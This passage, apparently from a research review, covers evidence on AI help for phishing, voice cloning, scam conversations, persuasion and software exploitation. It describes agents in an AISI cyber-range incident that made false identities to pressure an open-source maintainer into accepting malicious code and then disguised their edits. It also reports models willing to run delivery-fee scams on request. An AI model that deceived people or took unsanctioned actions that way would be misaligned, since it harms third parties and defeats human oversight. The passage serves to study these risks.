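The model uses an industry estimate of $136 for the money per success, and 2.35% as the middle value for the chance that a click pays. With a click rate of 53.8%, an AI email is then worth 53.8% × 2.35% × $136, or about $1.72, while an expert's email is worth about $1.73. AI's whole advantage therefore comes from speed. In the model, a person needs half an hour for an expert email and one minute to handle an AI one, so an hour yields two expert emails or sixty AI emails. After subtracting expenses and the worldwide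 average wage for the attacker's time, the profit is about $1.20 an hour for the expert and $98 for AI.

The dollar amounts are not very reliable. Nobody has good data on how often a click on a phishing link leads to a payment, so Heiding and colleagues used the rate at which visitors to commercial websites become customers. They also leave out the time an attacker needs to turn a click into money, which they say makes their profit estimates too high. The estimates depend heavily on the click rate too. Heiding and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to reach 9,878 people to recover the estimated $16,120 cost of developing such a system. If 10% of recipients clicked, as at TU Braunschweig, and everything else stayed the same, the attacker would have to reach about 69,000.

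Still, the ranking of the methods by profit is more robust than the profit estimates. AI without human help was the most profitable method under every combination of wages and payment rates that Heiding and colleagues tried. Human help brought two more clicks per hundred emails, but the added labor cost more than those clicks earned.

### Ratings of emails and actual clicks

Experiments that deceive real recipients are hard to get approved, so many researchers ask people to rate phishing emails instead. Two papers from 2026 that use this method are about personalisation.

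*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 180 working adults in the United States. Participants described their jobs, and GPT-4o wrote each of them eight phishing emails with four levels of detail. The lowest level used only the name of the workplace, and the highest added a coworker and a shared project. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases at the lowest level and 43.0% at the highest. On average, they rated the lowest-level emails 56.6 out of 100 for how convincing they were, and the highest-level emails 64.3. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest on both measures.

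These percentages come from answers to a hypothetical question and are not click rates, because participants knew that every email was fake and risked nothing by choosing the link. The survey also included no human-written emails, so it measures the effect of detail rather than the effect of AI.

About two thirds of participants' comments on personal details were favourable, and the rest mostly concerned details that were wrong, vague or out of place. Some participants became suspicious because a colleague would have sent that sort of request by chat. These objections may help to explain why longer profiles did not help at TU Braunschweig. Participants in the survey supplied accurate facts about themselves, while the TU Braunschweig system worked from web pages and sometimes mixed up people with similar names.

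In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used five models to write 17,916 phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. They sent none of the emails. A panel of AI models judged them on eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sender seemed credible. The AI emails scored far higher than 3,937 real phishing emails from an industry database, especially on personalisation, where the five models scored 75% to 92% and the real emails scored 8.6%.

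The researchers also asked 70 people to rate the suspiciousness of a small selection of emails on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. Participants who saw the AI emails found them slightly less suspicious than genuine business correspondence, which averaged 3.11 in that group.

The control group is a problem here too. The real phishing emails came from a database of reported attacks, which presumably contains many that were easy to recognise, and most were barely personalised. The raters also did not know the people the emails addressed, so they could not notice wrong details, which were what made the participants in Francia and colleagues' study suspicious.

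Chen and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed assess whether AI output resembles plausible phishing, while fewer measure whether anyone clicks, gives away information or pays. They warn against treating convincing text as evidence of effective phishing.

### Whether newer models do better

All the click experiments used models that are old by the standards of late 2026, so it matters whether newer models get more clicks. None of these studies isolates the effect of the model. To do that, a study would have to give successive models the same information and instructions, send their emails to comparable groups of people, and count the clicks.

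Heiding's own experiments come closest to a series. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), he and others tested GPT-4 on 112 people. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary, the AI emails reached click rates of up to 44% and those by human experts up to 79%. In the later experiment, both rates were 54%. Of the 35 points by which the gap closed, 25 came from a fall in the human rate, which improvements in AI cannot explain. The later system also researched each recipient, so the model was not the only difference between the two systems.

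Heiding and colleagues also graded the AI-written emails and would have left 71% of the 2024 emails unchanged, compared with 25% of those from 2023. The 2023 percentages are all multiples of 25, so they could come from as few as four emails.

One part of their work does hold the instructions constant. They had five models write emails to the same 50 fictional people, then used GPT-4o to flag the ones that looked suspicious. It flagged 50% of the emails by GPT-3.5, 14% of those by GPT-4o itself and 4% of those by o1-preview, a later OpenAI model. These figures are weak evidence of steady progress because they come from a program that was poor at this task. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the emails, it flagged every one from all five models.

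There is reason to expect AI-written phishing emails to improve somewhat. Czybik and colleagues used ChatGPT to profile a few consenting people and got better profiles than their small models had produced, but they did not test whether these led to more clicks. The expert also used the same kind of public information to write much more persuasive emails, reaching 24.2%. But generic emails from GPT-4o did no better than a recycled template, so better prose alone may add little.

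### AI as a phishing filter

The same models can also screen incoming email for signs of deception. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 381 emails, of which 363 were phishing or spam. It flagged 97.25% of those and none of the 18 legitimate ones. It flagged every AI-written email from the click experiment, including the ones that had fooled more than half of their recipients.

All ten emails that Claude missed were ordinary phishing of the sort found in public collections, and it caught only 81% of that group. Its near-perfect score on AI emails may partly reflect how similar they were, since 301 of the 363 came from the researchers' own system. GPT-4o caught far fewer, only 15% of the AI emails from the click experiment, and wrongly flagged two of the 18 legitimate ones.

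Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to show that a filter is safe to use. A filter that wrongly flags none of them could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 15%. Phishing makes up about 1% of all email, according to an estimate that Heiding and colleagues cite, so even a low false-alarm rate is a nuisance. Out of 10,000 emails, a filter that catches 97% of phishing would stop 97 attacks, but it would raise 99 false alarms if it wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate emails and almost 1,500 if it wrongly flagged 15%.

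Filters already in use may do much worse. The university's commercial spam filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues exposed to it. The researchers did not try a language model on these emails, so it is unclear whether Claude would have caught the ones the filter missed.

Chen and colleagues tested ten existing detectors, five from universities and five from industry, on large public collections. Nine did worse on AI-generated text than on human text. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector that did best on human text scored 0.78 on that text, 0.53 on AI-generated text, and 0.35 on emails from GPT-5.4, a more recent OpenAI model. The human and AI collections differed in other ways, so not all of the drop is due to AI authorship.

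AI-written phishing is hard to detect partly because honest people also use AI to write email. Chen and colleagues found that in human-written text, phishing was more persuasive than genuine email on every combination of techniques they measured, a difference that a detector could use. Most of that difference disappeared in AI-written text, because AI made the genuine emails more persuasive too, often by a larger amount than the phishing. A filter that looks for signs of AI authorship would also struggle to tell the two apart, and would block a lot of legitimate mail.

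Attackers also spend less per phishing email than defenders do. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of screening 1,000 emails with a leading 2025 model at roughly $3 to $9. That is under a cent each, but defenders have to screen all the genuine email too. If 1% of email is phishing, they spend between $0.34 and $0.89 on screening for every phishing email that arrives, while the sender spends three to five cents. Screening may still save defenders money because a successful attack costs so much more, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that it already does in some circumstances.

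Several of the recommended defences apply after someone clicks, because some emails will get through any filter and some people will click. Czybik and colleagues suggest requiring proof of identity beyond the password and limiting what any one account can reach. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, advises organisations to plan on the assumption that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

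## Voice calls, conversations and fake identities

Phishing experiments usually count clicks on a single email, which the attacker has to finish before the recipient reacts. In many other frauds, a caller can answer the doubts of the person on the line, a false colleague can spend weeks building trust before asking for anything, or a parent may act on a familiar voice without checking who is calling. Click rates don't measure the effect of these tactics. If stronger models mainly get better at conversation, imitating voices and keeping up a false identity, the email experiments will understate how much the models help attackers.

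Researchers have tested these abilities mostly through listening tests, role-play and studies of persuasion. No participant lost money to a criminal, so applying the results to fraud takes some care.

### Cloned voices

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, made from recordings of that person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 voices with a cheap commercial service. They played pairs of short recordings to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without telling them that any of the voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same" every time when both recordings were real and came from one person, 83% of the time when one of the two was a clone, and 11% of the time when the recordings came from two different people with similar voices.

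A larger study, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), roughly agrees with the experiment by Barrington and colleagues once each is measured against its own baseline, although its raw figure for clones is much lower. *VIPBench* collected judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners heard the same person in 59% of responses when one voice was a clone, 69% when both recordings were real and from one speaker, and 26% when the speakers were different. The rate for clones was therefore about three quarters of the way from the rate for different speakers to the rate for real recordings of one speaker (33 of 43 percentage points). In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, it was about four fifths of the way (72 of 89).

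Most of these listeners did not know the voices. In 78% of the judgments that Tang and Groh collected, the listener failed to identify the first speaker. People match familiar voices more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a clone that fools strangers could still fail when a fraudster uses it to imitate a relative or manager whose voice the victim knows well.

People are also poor at telling whether a voice is human. A separate group of 300 listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues correctly classified 67% of real voices and 61% of clones, where guessing would give 50%. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in the first experiments of *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that listeners took clones for human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI voices were generic ones that imitated nobody,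 listeners took them for human 41% of the time, against 81% for real voices. The real recordings were the same in both comparisons, so they probably scored lower alongside clones because the convincing clones made listeners doubt the real voices too.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played the openings of scam calls to 22 people, who correctly identified the speaker as human or AI only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing, even though the AI voices were generic. But the study used just two AI voices and two human readers, so the result may depend heavily on those four voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people classified both faces and voices significantly better than chance. Brief training may not help much, since it did not improve listeners' judgments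 in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*.

People are probably worse at detecting cloned voices in real calls, because participants in most of these tests were listening for fakes and someone answering the phone at work is not. But the tests used short recordings rather than conversations, and they don't show how many more people would fall for a fraudulent call in a cloned voice than for the same call from a human impostor. The attackers who phoned Twitter's staff in 2020 got in by posing as the IT help desk, and employees may not expect to recognize the voice of a help desk caller.

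### Calls and chats run by AI

AI can also hold the conversation itself. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested this for phishing by phone ("vishing") in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. An AI system phoned 240 people who had agreed to play employees of an invented company who held confidential information. Overall, 52% disclosed something sensitive, with a rate of 77% among people who had received no warning and 33% among those given the strongest warning. Each successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

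These figures show that a 2024 system could run such a call, but they can't show uplift because no human callers took part. The participants also had no secrets or money of their own at stake.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI agent with human partners in an experiment modelled on romance-baiting scams. In these scams, criminals spend weeks befriending or courting a victim by text before steering them into a fake investment. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted with two partners they believed were human. One was a person and the other was an AI agent built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers reported more trust in the AI, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human partners.

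That means about ten of the 22 volunteers complied with the AI's request and four with the human's. The same people answered both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many complied with both. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues expect them to be less effective than experienced scammers.

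The trust scores are stronger evidence than the app installations, and the volunteers' comments suggest a reason for the scores. The volunteers described the AI as attentive and always interested in what they had to say, and they sent it most of their messages. A program can keep up that attention across many chats at once much more easily than a person, who gets tired.

Real scam operations already use AI for part of this work. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors forced to run scams. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed after that reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Insiders did not describe AI running a whole scam. Forced labor was still cheaper than paying for a model, and gangs kept the final stage, in which victims hand over large sums, for their most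 experienced people. But in the operation that the researchers mapped most closely, 87% of staff worked on the earlier conversations, which AI handled well in the experiment.

A scammer also needs a model that will comply. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten models in 1,200 conversations about a common marketplace fraud, in which a seller offers a free item and asks the buyer to pay only for delivery. Eight of the models played the seller in almost every conversation, and when a model did so, the buyer paid 73% of the time. The test measured whether models would run a scam on request, so 73% is not an estimate of how often the public would pay. The model recognised the scam in 472 conversations, and the buyer usually kept the money in these, but the model still took it in 133. Only one kind of buyer stopped the scam, and the most compliant models got past even that kind by inventing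 an identity.

Filters for harmful text can miss such conversations. When Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three widely used filters, the filters flagged none of them, probably because each friendly, supportive message looks innocent on its own.

### Frontier models against expert persuaders

The best evidence on AI in conversation comes from politics and charity rather than crime. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, using leading models of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers preregistered the experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

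In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
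|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the next experiment, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

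The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to +1.6. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, that number closely tracked how persuasive they were, more so than the number of accurate claims did.

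In the fourth experiment, participants received a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Relative to the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Most of the gap arose because donors gave more, as the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

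The effects faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### From political persuasion to fraud

The experiments make it harder to argue that skilled human persuaders will stay ahead of AI in text. They also show that a model can persuade people to give money, although asking for a pound of somebody else's money for a well-known charity is much easier than asking for a bank transfer. For frauds that depend on whether the victim does something at all, such as revealing a password, the 6-point difference in how many people gave may be the more relevant result.

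Persuasion that fades is less of a problem for fraudsters than for political campaigns, because a fraudster may need a victim to believe a story for only ten minutes, while a campaign needs people to hold an opinion until election day.

However, fraudsters often can't use the speed and volume of argument that made AI so persuasive. Someone posing as a manager would look very odd if they answered each message with 300 words of argument within a second, and a phone call has to happen at a human pace. At that pace the AI only matched the debaters, though in the week-long chat experiment, where the human competition was much weaker, an AI that wrote short messages at a human pace still won more trust than the humans did. As with phishing emails, matching experts would still help criminals who can't afford to hire any.

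Fraud also depends on deceiving people about who is speaking and why. The AI in the political experiments argued for real policies and didn't have to impersonate anyone. Participants were bad at noticing false claims, and the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether they felt lied to. But someone who doubts a caller from the bank can hang up and ring the bank, and a clever argument does little to prevent that. Fraudsters may also benefit from hiding their intent, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people are less easily persuaded when they learn that a chatbot intends to persuade them.

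Researchers know less about the pressure tactics that fraud relies on, such as fear and urgency. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that persuasion experiments generally don't record how often models use manipulative tactics or whether those tactics change what people do. It also describes conflicting results on personalisation. One study found that messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. The results on tailored phishing emails were also mixed.

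### Anthropic's test of influence campaigns

Maintaining many false identities takes different skills from succeeding in one conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test of whether the model could run a political influence campaign by itself. The model worked on a simulated social network, where moderators and opponents tried to stop it. It had to discourage people from voting for a candidate in one scenario and inflame social divisions in the other. Anthropic used versions of its models that had received less training to refuse harmful requests.

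| Model | Voter suppression | Social division |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

The percentages are the average share of 70 success criteria that a model met, not the share of campaigns that succeeded. Mythos Preview met about four more criteria than Opus 4.6 in the first scenario and six more in the second. That is a modest gain for a model that Anthropic withheld from general release largely because it was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. However, the deception and software tests use different scales, so comparing them can't show that the model improved less at deception.

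Anthropic concluded that the model still needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not effectively manage networks of false personas or carry out large social engineering campaigns alone. Outside evaluators reached similar results. The model with its normal safety training met almost none of the criteria because it generally refused to start.

An influence campaign is a proxy for social engineering. Both need believable identities and messages that suit their audience, but a campaign tries to influence many people, while an attacker needs a particular person to take a specific action. The test involved no real people, so a high score would show that a model could organise a campaign, but not that anyone would believe it. Anthropic also did not report how a human team would have scored, so there is no baseline for measuring uplift.

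### A hacking test in which agents deceived people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a more direct example by accident in July 2026. It had given AI agents a hacking challenge on a cyber range, and some of them turned to real people outside it. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one run, and the other five models took none.

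In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It looked up the project's maintainers, who approve changes, and created several false identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

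The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. It is also unclear when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people rather than part of the test. But the faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent behaved this way when it had everything it needed to finish the task properly.

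The counts are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and it left accounts and material that later agents found and used. Mythos 5 therefore did not decide independently to break the rules in each of the nine affected runs.

Experts disagreed about how to interpret the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to calling the agents "rogue", since people had asked them to hack and given them the means. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety group Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Both views fit the evidence, because the agents were pursuing the goal AISI had set, but no one had suggested using deception to reach it.

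This case matters to the comparison because the agent combined social engineering with software exploitation. It tried to deceive the maintainer because that looked like a way to complete its technical task. If the maintainer had accepted the code, one deception could have exposed everyone who installed the software, a reach that normally requires an exploit. The attempt failed, so it is better evidence of what agents may try than of how well they deceive. Most cyber ranges have nobody to deceive, so scores there don't measure how often an agent would choose deception when that was easier than finding a flaw.

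## AI discovery and exploitation of software flaws

A claim that an AI model can hack may mean that the model found a flaw in a program, confirmed that the flaw was real, built a working exploit for it, or completed an intrusion into a network. A model can do one of these and fail at the next. Frontier models improved at all four in 2026. The evidence of a sudden improvement is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them, although finding them gets most of the publicity.

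### From a flaw to an intrusion

Anthropic's own results show that a model can find flaws that it cannot easily exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. The researchers did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in the kind of program that cloud companies use to keep customers apart on shared machines, but could not build a working exploit for it.

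Confirming flaws matters because every false report wastes the time of whoever has to check it. Anthropic paid outside experts to check reports by hand before sending them to developers. The experts' severity rating exactly matched the model's in 89% of 198 such reports.

An intrusion usually requires other steps besides an exploit, and some intrusions require no exploit at all. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. A successful intrusion therefore does not prove that a model discovered a software flaw.

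### Why software gives better feedback than people

Software gives faster feedback partly because many flaws can be checked automatically. Many serious flaws involve errors in how a program handles memory, and standard testing tools detect these errors when the program runs. Carlini and colleagues write that such tools separate real bugs from imagined ones perfectly. They sent 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 to the developers of the Firefox browser, and all of them turned out to be real.

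A model that writes phishing emails has no comparable test. Another model can judge the email, but the AI judges that Heiding and colleagues tried disagreed widely. Real recipients take hours or days to respond, and they become warier after noticing an attempt.

This may be one reason why models have improved faster at exploits than at deception, since developers can easily train a model on any task that a computer can mark. But the evidence for this is indirect. Carlini and colleagues mention easy verification to explain which flaws they looked for, not why the model improved. They also say that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, and that these emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Those improvements may be partly due to automatic marking, since programming exercises come with tests that a solution passes or fails.

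Some hacking tasks give clearer feedback than others. A flaw that shows one customer another customer's records may not cause a crash, so a tool that looks for crashes will miss it. An attacker practising on a private copy of a system also can't tell whether a security team would have noticed the attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of a 2026 OpenAI model, fits this pattern. On tests of vulnerability research and exploitation, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 85%. On tests of avoiding detection, they scored 52% and 51%. This compares only two models, and the small gain in avoiding detection could have other causes.

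### Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The more informative results come from tests that Anthropic and AISI had also run on Opus 4.6, the previous leading Claude model.

| Test | Result counted | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
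| Known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, several hundred attempts | Working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| About 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, one run each | Less severe crashes | about 250–275 | 595 |
| The same 7,000 entry points | Complete control of the program's execution | 0 | 10 |
| AISI's simulated company network | Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

Mythos Preview produced a little over twice as many of the less severe crashes, but complete takeovers went from none to ten and Firefox exploits rose about ninetyfold. This suggests that the model improved much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

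The Firefox figure counts 181 successful attempts, several of which may have used the same flaw. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed them. The test covered only the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the code in web pages.

Exploits were also a main reason Anthropic restricted access to the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic offered the model through Project Glasswing to a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could secure important software first (Anthropic, 2026). The company later replaced this arrangement with three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

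Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, but warn that the transition "may be tumultuous". They compare language models to fuzzing tools, which attackers used to find flaws but which are now a routine part of software security. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier was sceptical of the restriction. He called the project "a fantastic PR move" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic had some reason to withhold them, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, but outsiders had to take many of its claims on trust.

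### Later models on the same tests

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by outside researchers at Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same spring, was about three months ahead.

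Epoch AI explained why some commentators had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Several early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 but considerably weaker than the version Glasswing members received. Many of the older benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models, since both scored near the maximum.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to its system card, which Epoch AI quotes, the model was "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on skills such as exploit development, but far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. On CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end hacking tasks from the evaluation company Irregular, Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%.

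AISI also measures progress by estimating how long a task a model can complete. It times human experts on hacking exercises, or asks experts to estimate the time, and then finds the exercise length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that its estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded the faster trend.

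How far they beat it is unclear, because the exercises had become too easy to measure the upper limit of a model's ability. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI had deliberately set a low limit on computing.

ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model scored only 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit. The model may also have seen descriptions of the older ones in its training data, a problem that led Anthropic to test Mythos Preview on undiscovered flaws.

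GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a much larger benchmark of 898 flaws. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of those flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires. If OpenAI used the standard version, the model exploited about 61–71% of the flaws that could be exploited that way.

### AISI's simulated networks

Benchmarks like these give a model one flaw or one program at a time, while AISI's cyber ranges test whole attacks. In one range, The Last Ones, the target is a small company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first look to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment. A third, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI built it to be much harder than the other two.

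| Range | Model | Results published | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
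| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve the cyber range The Last Ones. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview solved it in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten, a difference that could be chance, but the later version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower.

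Zero Energy removed an important weakness of AISI's earlier ranges, which contained a deliberately built route to takeover that a model only had to find. It had no planted route and stronger security controls. AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps on the network, and the NCSC reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every run that finished. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of a technical fault.

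AISI had expected the range to last much longer. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI called "original and experimental security research" and had not seen in its ranges before. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions.

In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines featured the fastest run instead, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some also compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it, and does not show how long human attackers would need.

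The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security team was watching or responding, and one Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The software also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

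A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. Phishing is one of the main ways to get such a foothold. The Last Ones also began after initial access. AISI's results therefore mostly show what a model can do once it is inside a network, and a better phishing email would make that ability more useful. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

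Other conditions made the task harder or at least different. The models had no internet access and no real users to deceive. The network was also smaller and tidier than most company networks, so the models had less to search through but fewer forgotten machines and old accounts to exploit. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better software around the model or human guidance might improve them.

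Irregular's findings on GPT-6 Astra seem to contradict AISI's. Irregular found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not successfully attack any "fully hardened targets", whereas AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened. The two evaluators probably mean different things by "hardened", and Irregular's targets did not have AISI's setup mistake. A company cannot tell from either result whether its own network would withstand an attack.

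The change from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, to GPT-6 Astra, which always succeeded, may also overstate the difference in their abilities. On Irregular's shorter network attack tests, they scored 94% and 100%. Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. A model that succeeded at each step 94% of the time would complete a 20-step attack only 29% of the time, while one that succeeded at each step 99% of the time would complete it 82% of the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a modest improvement can turn steady failure into frequent success. AISI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

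None of the models in the December test appears in the published results for the earlier ranges, and AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for any Anthropic model, so the results do not show that OpenAI's models are better at hacking than Anthropic's. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference.

### Older tools and human researchers

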